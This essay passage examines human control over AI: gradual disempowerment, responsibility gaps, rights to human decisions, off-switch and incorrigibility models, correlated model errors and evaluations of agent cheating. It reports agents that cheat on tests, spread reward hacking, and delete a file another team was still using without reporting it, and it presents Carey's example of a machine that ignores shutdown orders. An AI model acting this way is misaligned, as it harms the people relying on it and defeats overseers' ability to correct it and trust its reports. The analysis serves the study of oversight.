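Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could keep all their formal rights and still lose influence over the economy, culture and the state. No machine would have to rebel or deceive anyone. The process they describe runs roughly as follows:

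1. Institutions serve people partly because they need them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers.
2. AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute, so institutions replace people one role at a time.
3. People can no longer put pressure on an institution by leaving, refusing to cooperate or withholding their money.
4. The institution responds more to whatever it still depends on, such as investors, rival institutions or the owners of machines.
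5. Changes in one area reinforce those in another. Companies that no longer need workers, for example, can use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion.

Suppose a city's residents pay 60% of its revenue and automated businesses pay the rest. If a bad budget drove away a quarter of the residents, the city would lose about 15% of its revenue. If residents paid only 5%, the same departures would cost it 1.25%. Residents would have the same votes in both cases, but in the second the council could more easily ignore them between elections.

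The council could also lose control of the budget. Suppose it has 100 hours to review 200 proposals from the machine, or half an hour for each. If the number of proposals doubles every year, there are 6,400 after five years, and the council has less than a minute for each. It still approves every item, and no law has changed. The historian Yuval Noah Harari fears something like this on a larger scale. In remarks that Castro quotes, he says that within 5 to 20 years "all humans will just have no idea what is happening anymore."

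A council could slow the machine down, but competition makes that hard to sustain. Suppose two software companies have machines that constantly improve their products. One company releases every change immediately, and its product improves by 3% a week. The other waits for its staff to approve each change, and its product improves by 2%. After a year, the first company's product is about 66% better than the second's, and after two years it is about 2.8 times as good. Even if the slower company's managers value human control as much as anyone, they will have to give up most of the approvals or lose their customers.

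Some people in the industry think this is already happening. An OpenAI employee who writes as "roon," quoted by Mowshowitz, says that being easy to persuade of AI's importance has long been the best predictor of an organization's success. He adds that organizations end up "giving more of oneself to it," whatever their original goals. O'Shei (2026), in *Human control over AI is more than an engineering problem*, makes a similar point in reply to a post by Altman. O'Shei argues that programmers are free to refuse AI coding tools, but those who refuse will lose their jobs because colleagues who use the tools will outperform them. Neither writer gives figures for this pressure, so both accounts are informed opinions.

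The 1983 rules offer little protection against this process. If the whole city needs the plant's electricity every minute, an operator in the outer loop still has a working stop button, but pressing it would do too much harm.

### Replies to the argument

The right to vote does not depend on work. Retired people do little paid work and still have a great deal of political influence in many countries, which suggests that formal rights can be enough for a group to keep its influence. But they live in societies that depend on many other people's work and cooperation, so their example does not show whether a whole population could keep its influence without working.

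Ownership could replace work as a source of influence. If residents owned the automated businesses through a public fund, the city would still depend on residents for its revenue. But a few people may own most of the businesses, and owners who want the highest return have the same reasons as everyone else to let machines make the decisions.

Machines might also help people keep control. An AI adviser could tell a resident which of the 6,400 proposals affected her street and warn her when the council had stopped paying attention. The researcher Boaz Barak, whose proposal Mowshowitz discusses, wants to use AI to monitor other AI and to keep well-behaved systems ahead of dangerous ones. According to Mowshowitz, even this plan would require a cap on the rate of progress, which Barak does not know how to set. Good advisers also don't remove the competitive pressure. An adviser that faithfully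 served the slower software company might well recommend dropping the approvals, and its rival's adviser would give the same advice.

An agreement that binds all competitors deals with the pressure more directly. If the law required both software companies to wait for human approval, neither would lose customers to the other by waiting. This is the reasoning behind OpenAI's proposal for shared limits. It would work only if the companies could check on one another and no important competitor stayed out. The proposal is also in tension with another part of OpenAI's statement, which credits competition with driving progress, giving people choice and helping to prevent a concentration of power. Competition may do all of that, but it also puts anyone who slows down alone at a disadvantage.

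Competitive pressure is weaker in some institutions than in others. A city can survive its council spending an extra month on the budget, and courts are slow partly by design. Armies and software companies have much less time to decide. Human authority may therefore last longest in public institutions with few direct rivals, which also make many of the decisions about purposes. But these institutions depend on the wider economy for revenue, so they would not be fully protected from the pressure.

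### Evidence that people are losing influence

Counting automated tasks would not show whether Kulveit and colleagues are right. Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26% of its research and development work in August measures who does the work, and people could hand over much more of it and still keep their authority. Approval rates are not much better evidence, since a council that accepts 99% of the machine's proposals may have stopped thinking about them, or the proposals may be good.

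A more informative test would be whether decisions change when people's wishes do. If voters replaced a council that favored roads with one that favored buses, spending should shift toward buses. If spending repeatedly failed to shift after such elections, and neither law nor lack of money explained why, the residents' authority would have become largely formal. Researchers could run this test in cities that had automated their budgets to different degrees and compare the results.

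Reversals would also be useful evidence. An organization that has taken back an automated decision and survived has shown that it still has a choice. If organizations that tried this regularly failed, or stopped trying because they expected to fail, competition would be overriding their preferences. Governments could also track how much of their revenue comes from people's work, and the share of companies' decisions about goals, as opposed to methods, that machines make. Mowshowitz reports a similar proposal from Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, which wants governments to receive regular reports on how far the leading AI companies have automated the relevant work.

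If machines came to do most of the work in an economy while public spending continued to follow elections and companies that required human approval kept their customers, that would count against the argument. It would show that people's influence depends less on their labor than Kulveit and colleagues suppose. No economy has yet automated enough of its work to test this.

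## The case for human decisions that someone must answer for

Elections can give residents influence over a city's budget, but they do little for one person if a machine wrongly refuses her a housing benefit. She may want an explanation, an apology, compensation, or a chance to argue with whoever made the decision. Several philosophers and lawyers argue that only human decision-makers can provide some of these things, and that greater accuracy doesn't make up for losing them.

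### The responsibility gap

People are normally responsible for what they do only if they knew the relevant facts and could have acted differently. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) applies this condition to machines. An ordinary machine's manual describes what the machine will do, so the operator has control over it and is therefore responsible for it. Someone who burns down their house while using a candle properly is responsible for the fire. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because people don't expect candles to explode.

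A machine that learns fits neither case. Matthias imagines an elevator system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. The executive misses a meeting, and the company loses a lot of money. Nobody gave the elevator a wrong command. The manufacturer might be able to prove that average waiting times would eventually reach a minimum, but it could not have predicted this delay, because the system had changed its own settings since it was installed. The system learns by trial and error, so its mistakes are not necessarily a sign of bad design. Matthias uses the term "responsibility gap" for cases like this, where a machine does harm and nobody had enough control over it to be fairly blamed.

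In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) asks who would be responsible if a robot aircraft deliberately bombed soldiers who had laid down their weapons. Its programmers may have warned the army that this could happen, and they can't control the choices of a machine that learns, just as parents can't control their grown children. The commanding officer sent the aircraft into battle but did not choose the target. Punishing the aircraft would be pointless unless it could suffer. Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who are independent enough to escape their commanders' control but not mature enough to bear the blame. Sparrow argues that using these weapons would be unethical because even an enemy is owed someone who can answer for the decision to kill them.

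Neither argument assumes that the machine performs worse than a person, so both still apply when the two perform equally well. But patients already suffer harm for which nobody is to blame, as when a nurse makes a reasonable judgment and misses a heart attack. In the earlier emergency department example, nurses seriously harmed 180 of 60,000 patients a year and a better machine would harm 120. Suppose that carelessness causes 30 of the nurses' 180 errors. Keeping the nurses would then mean that someone was to blame in 30 cases, but it would also mean 60 more injured patients, and few patients would want that. If the machine only matched the nurses, keeping them would harm no additional patients, and even a weak preference for having someone to blame could be reason enough to keep them.

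The responsibility gap may also be narrower than Matthias suggests. A hospital can stop its software from learning while in use, test it, and find that it misses 2 heart attacks in every 1,000. Matthias rightly replies that a statistic doesn't rule out a particular error, but whoever read the statistic and installed the software anyway accepted a known risk and can be asked to justify that decision.

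### Meaningful human control

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, want designers to prevent responsibility gaps in advance. The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from debates about autonomous weapons, where it was popular but vague. They define it by two necessary conditions:

- Tracking: the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it, and to the facts that matter to those reasons. If the reasons or the facts were different, it would behave differently.
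- Tracing: at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and what effects it may have, and also understands that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects.

A good record is not enough for tracking. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a program that told wolves from huskies in photographs, apparently without mistakes, by checking for snow in the background, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. A person's presence is not enough either. Someone who presses a button whenever a light comes on takes part in the process but doesn't control it in any useful sense.

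A real benefits decision shows how the conditions work. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, retells the data scientist Cathy O'Neil's account of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check flagged her by mistake. The error was discovered only because one conscientious person looked into it. Suppose, for illustration, that the software had matched her name and birth date to another woman's criminal record.

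This system fails the tracking condition. The agency's reason for refusing an applicant is a disqualifying record, but the software would refuse Taylor whether or not she had one. The system would also fail if lawmakers decided to ignore old, minor offenses and the software kept counting them.

It could fail the tracing condition even if everyone involved meant well. The company that sells the software might know it confuses people with common names, but assume the agency checks each match. The official who signs the refusals might accept responsibility for them, but believe the matches are reliable. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same split in weapons, where the programmers understand the machine and the commanders feel responsible for it, but nobody does both.

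The agency could fix the system without having a person decide each case. It could require more identifying details for a match, test the software on applicants known to have no record, and update it whenever the rules changed. It could also make a named official answer for the system, and give that official its error rates and the power to suspend it. The software could then be under meaningful human control even if it refused thousands of people whose applications no official had read.

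This kind of control therefore guarantees people only a small role when the machine matches them on every task. A machine could respond to the relevant reasons as well as a caseworker does. Tracing still requires a person, however good the machine is, but that person can work far from the individual decision. The conditions don't guarantee good decisions either. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven acknowledge that a system under meaningful human control can pursue bad goals. Software that faithfully applied a cruel eligibility rule, for example, could pass both tests.

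### Who should judge a person

Some writers object to machines making individual decisions at all. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote a program in the 1960s that imitated a psychotherapist, and was appalled when psychiatrists proposed using such programs to treat patients. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he argued that computers should not do some tasks even if they can. He especially opposed replacing people in relationships that involve respect, understanding and love. The AI researcher John McCarthy had asked what judges know that we cannot tell a computer. Weizenbaum thought this was the wrong question, because the limits on using computers are a matter of what we ought to do.

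Weizenbaum also argued that people should not give computers tasks that demand wisdom because nobody knew how to make computers wise. This objection is about performance, so it would not apply to a machine that matched humans on every task. Solove and Matsumi (2024) rely partly on a similar objection, that automated decisions give too much weight to whatever is easy to quantify. A machine at parity would weigh the rest of a person's life as well as a judge does. Weizenbaum's remaining argument is that a person in trouble should deal with someone who has lived a human life. This is plausible for therapy, but it is unclear from his appeal to respect exactly which official decisions the argument covers.

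Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* that in a democracy, people who judge others should themselves be liable to judgment. A juror who convicts someone of theft, for example, could one day be tried for theft under the same law. They argue that this makes judgment a form of self-rule, and they consider it one of the best reasons for keeping the jury. On this view, robots should not serve as jurors until they can also be defendants.

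This argument applies however well a machine judges, since even one that never convicted an innocent person would not be subject to its own verdicts. But *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges* (Ebrahimi Afrouzi, 2023) replies that role-reversibility is valuable because of the ends it serves, and that AI judges might achieve those ends by other means. For example, the prospect of standing trial may discourage human judges from being harsh with people unlike themselves, but a machine with no group to favor might not need that deterrent.

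In a later article, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) argue that role-reversibility makes mercy possible and that mercy can't be automated, even in principle. Whether they are right depends on what mercy means. If it means giving a lighter sentence when the circumstances call for one, a machine at parity could do it as well as a judge. If it means that someone who might have needed forgiveness chooses to forgive, only a fellow human can show it. A defendant might reasonably care about this difference, but would probably care more about the length of the sentence.

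The argument is also limited in scope: it applies best to verdicts and punishments, less clearly to benefits, and hardly at all to most triage work, since measuring a patient's blood pressure does not involve passing judgment on the patient. Even in court, judges' exposure to the law they apply is sometimes only formal, because wealthy judges are unlikely ever to be charged with benefit fraud.

Pope Leo XIV calls for human oversight of a broader group of decisions. In *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita* (2026), an address to AI scientists on October 30, he said that putting people on a target list or in a border control database risks reducing them to a data point, and that machines do not know from within what love, work or responsibility mean. In the English text that Marcus (2026) reproduces in *Report from the Vatican*, he said that decisions about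 life, freedom and the use of force must remain subject to "effective, informed and responsible human oversight." He also urged governments to move toward banning lethal autonomous weapons.

He introduced this point by saying that certain decisions must never be delegated, which is stricter than requiring oversight. If a border agency let software decide each case while an informed official supervised the system, it might satisfy a requirement for oversight, but it would have delegated the decisions. A ban on delegation fits his concern about reducing people to data better, because supervising a system doesn't require anyone to consider the traveler as a person.

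The idea that automated decisions are disrespectful is disputed even for weapons. Sparrow later argued that autonomous weapons convey disrespect for the enemy in a way that accepted weapons do not. *Robots and Respect* (2016) replies that this distinction is illusory. Artillery crews, for instance, rarely know anything about the people they kill, so if impersonal killing is wrong, much of ordinary warfare is wrong too. Human decisions outside war can also be impersonal, since bureaucracies treated people as file numbers long before they had computers. An official can give an applicant personal consideration only if they have the time and freedom to do so.

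### Huq's case for a better machine instead

Huq asks what could justify a general right to have a person decide, and considers four possible grounds:

- human decisions might be more accurate across the population;
- people might have an interest in taking part in the decision and hearing the reasons for it;
- a machine's decision might not be properly reasoned or fitted to the individual;
- machine decisions might have harmful effects on society as a whole.

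Huq finds that none of them supports such a right. The first fails if the machine performs as well as humans. The others are harder to dismiss, but he points out that human minds are opaque too, and that the line between human and machine decisions is less clear than it looks. People choose the data and design the software, so the difference is often when they are involved.

Insisting on human judgment can also do harm. In 2018, after pressure from residents, Flint, Michigan, gave up a highly effective machine-learning tool for locating defective water pipes. The people who then chose where to dig found far fewer of them. Huq argues in Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong* that appeals to a person can make results worse. Suppose a machine gives the wrong grade to 50 of 1,000 students. Wealthy parents appeal, and human reviewers correct 10 of the mistakes but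 also raise 20 grades that were right. That leaves 60 wrong grades instead of 50, and the new errors favor the wealthy.

Huq would therefore replace the right to a human decision with a right, enforceable in court, to a "well-calibrated machine decision." This right would address discrimination, privacy and due process by testing and improving the whole system. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* suggests that the public may eventually demand that AI make government decisions.

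This is a strong reply to anyone who wants a person involved for the sake of accuracy, but a weaker one to someone whose case was decided wrongly. If a well-calibrated system decides 10,000 applications and gets 2% wrong, 200 people need someone to correct their cases, however well the system works on average. A second machine might make those corrections as accurately as a person, but the agency would still owe those 200 people an explanation of why it accepted a 2% error rate.

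Huq and the defenders of role-reversibility disagree about fewer cases than one might expect, because Huq's argument covers only frequent decisions with plenty of past data, such as welfare, hiring, bail and sentencing. It leaves out many matters that now go to trial. But that limit reflects what machines could do in 2020. Huq argues that technical constraints should set the limits of machine decisions, so if machines could handle a trial as well as a jury does, this approach would offer no obvious reason to keep the jury.

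### What the law requires

European law comes closest to a right to a human decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if a contract makes the automated decision necessary, a law authorizes it or the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

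The leading case on Article 22 concerned the German credit agency SCHUFA. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to make a loan. A company therefore can't avoid Article 22 just by having an employee sign off on the computer's answer.

Some of the reasons behind Article 22, such as preventing errors and discrimination, concern how well decisions are made. When the European Commission was drafting the rule's predecessor in the early 1990s, it also worried that officials would treat a computer's result as objective and abandon their own responsibility. That concern remains even if the machine performs as well as a human, as does a person's interest in being heard. However, the rule's exceptions, which include consent, show that EU lawmakers did not consider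 automated decisions wrong in themselves.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk systems, such as those used to assess benefit claims, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, override its output and stop it. This requirement was due to apply from August 2, 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone it to December 2, 2027, for most high-risk uses and to August 2, 2028, for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

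The stated purpose of Article 14 is to prevent or minimize risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. This justifies human oversight mainly by how well it works, and once the machine matches humans, the justification holds only if overseers still catch something the machine misses. Protecting fundamental rights might be a more lasting reason for oversight if those rights include having a person consider one's case, but Article 14 doesn't say that they do.

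Under California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, health insurers may use AI to review requests for treatment, but only a doctor or another qualified health professional may deny, delay or change care on the ground that it isn't medically necessary. The law's sponsor, Senator Josh Becker, argued that an algorithm cannot fully understand a patient's history and needs and may make biased or mistaken decisions. That reason would no longer apply if AI matched humans on every task. But the law restricts refusals and not approvals, which suggests another reason that would still apply: a patient who is refused treatment has a stronger claim to an answer from a person than one whose treatment is approved.

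In 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court held that due process forbids judges to use a computer's risk score as the deciding factor in whether an offender can be supervised safely in the community. Huq reads the ruling as requiring a human judge. Due process might still require one if the scores were as good as a judge's predictions, but the ruling does not establish that.

### The moral crumple zone

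A person kept on so that someone is answerable may end up as a scapegoat. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares such people to a car's crumple zone, which is designed to collapse in a crash to protect the driver. When a system fails, the nearest human operator takes the blame despite having little control over the failure, which protects the technology and its makers. Elish's examples include the accident at Three Mile Island, where public accounts emphasized the operators' errors although the control room had given them confusing information.

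A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 shows how difficult it can be to divide the blame. An Uber self-driving test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. Its software had detected her more than five seconds earlier but never classified her as a pedestrian. The safety driver, who had been looking at a phone, was charged with negligent homicide and later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company. The driver had clearly failed at the job, but Uber had designed that job, which was to watch a machine that usually needed no help.

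Parity makes this problem worse. As the machine improves, the person can be expected to notice fewer of its mistakes but must still answer for them. Green (2021) argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that oversight rules can give a false sense of security and help agencies and vendors avoid accountability. Matthias also objects that if an expert had to check every one of a machine's diagnoses, the machine would be useless in the places that need it most, where no expert is available.

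Champagne and Tonkens suggest in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare* that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept "blank check" responsibility for whatever an autonomous weapon does. Volunteering makes the burden fairer, and a senior official has more power over the system than an operator does. But agreeing to take the blame doesn't make someone guilty. A general who accepted responsibility for a robot aircraft could owe the victims' families an explanation and could resign, but punishing the general for murder would still be unjust if the general had taken every reasonable precaution.

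### Holding the maker or owner liable

Compensation doesn't require a guilty person. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven note that strict liability, which applies without proof of fault, requires only simple causal control, while criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge and intention. Suppose a hospital had to pay $200,000 to every patient seriously harmed by triage, whoever or whatever made the mistake. If nurses harmed 180 patients a year, it would pay $36 million, or $600 for each of its 60,000 patients. If the better machine harmed 120, it would pay $24 million, or $400 each. Every victim would be compensated, and the hospital would have a financial reason to choose the safer option. That reason supports the comparison rule, so strict liability is no argument for keeping people in the work.

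Existing law partly covers harm caused by AI. The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to software, including AI, placed on the market after December 8, 2026. Injured people must prove that the product was defective, but not that its maker was careless. Courts can presume a defect if the technology makes proof excessively difficult. A machine that performs as well as a good nurse might not count as defective just because it makes an occasional mistake, so people harmed by that mistake could receive nothing. The directive also doesn't cover purely financial losses, such as a wrongly refused benefit.

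If the owner is liable, victims don't have to prove a defect. German law already works this way for cars. A car's keeper generally has to pay for injuries the car causes, even if nobody drove badly. Making the machine liable would be much less useful. Leo XIV warned that giving AI systems legal personhood could obscure human responsibility and leave victims facing "a faceless entity." Victims could also go uncompensated, because a company could assign a risky decision to a system that owned almost nothing.

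Paying for harm, however, doesn't explain it or change the rule that caused it. A hospital could pay for every mistake and also require its medical director to answer for the triage software. Unlike the nurse at the desk, the director can study the software's errors over months, choose a different system or withdraw the software. It would be unfair to blame the director for a mistake nobody could have foreseen, but fair to ask why the hospital uses the software and what the hospital has changed since the last patient was hurt.

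## The case for human control as a safeguard against misjudged machines

A hospital may have misjudged its triage software when it installed it, and someone has to be able to act on that discovery. A medical director who can withdraw the software can do that, as well as answer for the software.

Suppose one company trains its triage software on patients' later health, while another trains its software to keep waits short for patients rated urgent. On ordinary days, both programs assign the same urgency levels as the nurses. During a flu outbreak, when staff can't see everyone in time, the second program could keep its waiting times short by rating fewer patients urgent. A trial held on ordinary days would not reveal this difference.

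Matching humans on every task doesn't show that a machine has the right aims. Its aims are the outcomes its choices promote, including in situations that nobody has tested. Supporters of human control argue that people should therefore keep the power to stop and correct a machine until they know what its aims are. The idea dates back to at least 1951, when Alan Turing suggested in a radio talk that people might keep machines subservient by turning off the power "at strategic moments."

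### The off-switch game

A machine built to pursue a fixed goal usually can't achieve it once someone has switched it off, so it has a reason to disable the switch. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) looked for conditions under which a machine would do better by leaving the switch alone. Their machine tries to do what is best for a person but is unsure what that is. It can act without asking, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or propose the action and let the person either approve it or switch the machine off.

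Suppose the act is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting without asking is worth 2 on average (0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10). If the person knows the true value, they approve the act if it is good and block it if it is bad, so deferring to them is worth 6 on average (0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0).

People also make mistakes. If the person gives the wrong answer with probability *e*, they sometimes block a good act and sometimes approve a bad one, and deferring is worth:

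*0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 − 10e*

This is more than 2 only while *e* is below 0.4. The limit falls as the machine becomes surer that the act is good:

| Machine's probability that the act is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring | Deferring is better while *e* is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 − 10*e* | 0.4 |
| 0.9 | 8 | 9 − 10*e* | 0.1 |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 − 10*e* | 0.01 |
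| 1 | 10 | 10 − 10*e* | never |

The last column shows the machine's chance of being wrong if it acts. When a good act gains as much as a bad one loses, the machine should defer only to someone who judges what people want better than it does. This applies the comparison rule to knowledge of human wishes. If both judge equally well, acting and deferring are worth the same, and a machine that already knows how good an act is gains nothing by asking.

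Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept this consequence. In their example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child a big red off switch. Designers also cannot solve the problem by making the machine as unsure as possible about what people want, because a machine with no idea what they want is of little use.

The person may have to be very reliable. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, describes an assistant deciding whether to book a hotel whose value to the user could be anything from −10 to 90, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is worth 40 on average and asking first is worth 40.5, so asking first is worse if the user's answer is misleading more than about 1.2% of the time. That standard is hard to meet because people misstate their wishes, sometimes even to themselves.

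Some researchers see no harm in this. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites work by Milli and colleagues showing that when people are not perfectly rational, a machine that acts on their underlying preferences can serve them better than one that follows orders. But the machine needs a good model of those preferences, and Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) shows what can happen when the model is wrong.

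In Carey's example, a machine chooses between a safe act worth 1 and a risky act that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. Only the person knows which. There is also a 10% chance that the programmers typed a plus sign instead of a minus, in which case the machine calculates that the risky act is worth either 2 or 54. The machine can learn from the person's orders which of the two cases it is in, but the risky act scores higher under the faulty formula in both, so it ignores the orders, including an order to shut down. As a result, the person loses 50 in 5% of games, which averages 2.5 per game across all games. No game can yield more than 2, so the person loses on average whatever they do.

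A shutdown command that works regardless of the machine's calculations changes the result, because the person can order the safe act and shut the machine down if it begins the risky one. That yields 1 in nine games out of ten and 0 in the tenth, an average of 0.9. Carey adds that this fails if the machine can avoid the situations in which the command works. He recommends a small, simple shutdown module that engineers can verify separately and that the rest of the system has no incentive to remove, even if much of its programming is wrong.

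A machine that knows what people want as well as they do thus has no reason to defer to them. But a machine with Carey's faulty formula would ignore the person just as confidently as one that really did know better, so people cannot use its confidence to tell which of the two they have. The case for control has to rest on the designer's doubt about the machine, which can persist even when the machine is no longer uncertain about what people want.

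### Keeping a way back

An employer who hires the wrong person can usually dismiss them. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) compares a system that resists correction to an employee crafty enough to block every attempt to dismiss them. Being able to reverse a decision has its own value, called option value, which a designer can estimate.

Suppose a hospital is 90% confident that its triage software has the right aims. If the software does, handing all triage over to it brings 10 units of benefit a year for ten years. If it does not, the handover does 50 units of harm a year, and the fault becomes obvious after the first year.

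| | Software is sound (90%) | Software is faulty (10%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand over for good | 100 | −500 | 40 |
| Hand over, but keep the ability to take the desk back | 100 | −50 | 85 |

Both options are better on average than never handing over. Option value is therefore a reason to spend up to 45 units on keeping a way back, for instance by having nurses run the desk one day a week, but not a reason to reject the software. The calculation assumes that someone will notice the fault and that the nurses can still do the work. Later evidence on human control is relevant to both assumptions.

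The option value of human control depends on what people could still undo. Neth borrows an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a machine carries out a plan to stop climate change that permanently turns the sky orange. Switching the machine off afterward would not turn the sky blue again. Neth argues that even if machines almost always deferred to humans, a single exception of this kind could be catastrophic.

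Most reported accidents with today's AI agents do no lasting damage. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public user reports. An AI classifier rated 3.4% of the incidents as irreversible or critical and 17.1% as costly to repair. Nearly all the others did no real damage or caused losses that users could recover. Nobody has verified the reports, and they don't show how often agents go wrong per task. If the proportions are roughly right, though, requiring human approval only for irreversible acts would address much of the worst harm and leave agents free to do everything else.

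Waiting for approval can also do permanent harm. A patient with a heart attack may die while the software waits for a nurse to confirm the urgency level. For such decisions, people would have to rely on controlling the system's rules, as they do with a reactor's emergency cooling.

### When copies fail together

Nurses at 100 hospitals make different mistakes on different days, but if all the hospitals use the same software, one fault can affect them all at once. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that a small number of models already underpin services in health care, finance and education, so one flaw can spread across several sectors. It adds that separately developed models may also share weaknesses.

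Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, give a formula for the problem. Suppose *N* systems each make errors with variance *σ²*, and the average correlation between the errors of any two is *ρ*. The variance of their average error is then:

*(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²*

Adding systems shrinks the first term toward zero but leaves the second unchanged. If the errors are unrelated, *ρ* is 0 and a large enough group cancels them out. If *ρ* is 0.5, at least half the variance remains however many systems are added.

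The researchers asked seven language models to trade in 64 invented market situations. They then measured how similar the trades were after removing each model's response to the gap between an asset's price and its true value. About half of the remaining variance was common to the models, so it would not average out across them. More capable models behaved more alike, and sharing a developer made no significant difference.

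In a simulated market, this similarity helped when the information was good, because more AI traders brought prices closer to true values. But when every AI trader read the same false commentary, a market with only AI traders mispriced the asset by five to seven times the baseline. A simulated market with one asset differs greatly from a hospital, and Ross and colleagues leave open whether the pattern would hold in other fields.

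Evidence from other tasks supports this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often agree even when both are wrong, and that more accurate models do so more often. In a programming study described in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), majority voting among five models' programs improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if their errors had been independent.

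Bad behavior can also spread between AI systems. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents built on six models. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Rejecting the cheat did not reliably stop the spread, since 34% of agents cheated after seeing an AI reviewer reject a teammate's cheat.

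Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that decisions can get worse overall when everyone adopts the same algorithm, even if it is more accurate than what each used before. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) replies that a single algorithm could combine the information in many different ones and do as well or better. This is a good answer about average accuracy, but it does less to reduce the risk of a rare fault, because a fault in the combined system can still cause failures wherever it is used.

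### When a less accurate check is worth having

A second machine is a good backup only if it is unlikely to fail in the same way as the first, and these findings make that doubtful. A person who is less accurate overall may still notice what both machines miss, because people tend to make different mistakes from machines.

The hospital described earlier treats 60,000 patients a year, and its software seriously harms 120 of them. If nurses reviewed every decision, they might prevent 60 of those injuries but harm 90 other patients by changing correct decisions. The review would then leave 30 more people injured in an ordinary year.

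Now suppose the software might develop a fault that would injure 6,000 more patients before anyone outside the desk noticed. With the nurses reviewing its decisions, the hospital stops it after 1,000. The review prevents more injuries than it causes if:

*yearly chance of such a fault × 5,000 > 30*

The chance has to be above 0.6% a year. If the nurses' review costs $3 million and the hospital values avoiding a serious injury at $200,000, the cost equals another 15 injuries, and the break-even chance rises to 0.9%.

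A lighter check can be worthwhile even when the risk is much smaller. Suppose the nurses review only one case in 20 and can have the software suspended but cannot change individual decisions, so they no longer spoil correct ones. The review costs $150,000, less than the cost of one injury. Even if they take longer to spot the fault and 2,000 patients are injured first, the check is worth its cost if the yearly chance of a fault is above about 0.02%, or once in 5,000 years. False alarms would raise that threshold somewhat.

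The numbers are invented, but they show that a check on the system as a whole can be justified even where checking each decision does harm. They also show that this argument may leave little work for people. The checker doesn't have to be human, since a machine whose faults were unrelated to the software's would work just as well. The evidence on shared errors suggests that buying a model from another company may not be enough to provide that independence.

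### Capability and conduct

How likely is a capable machine to misbehave? Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup launched in December 2026, includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It covers 20 models and 25 scenarios. In one of them, as Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, an agent asked to free up shared storage deleted a file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives the extremes and several results in between:

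| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

A hospital could not infer a model's conduct from its ability. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that every model it analyzed tried to cheat on some cybersecurity tests, and that more capable models did so neither more nor less often. The institute concludes that conduct depends substantially on how developers train a model, not just on how capable it is. Training, rather than ability, may therefore explain the table's results for GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, which are among the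 most capable models available.

Cheating can also make a machine look more capable than it is. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. The models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating. Anyone who used the pass rate to compare the models with human experts would have overestimated the models by more than half. The strictest instructions against cheating cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, although four models cheated more under them.

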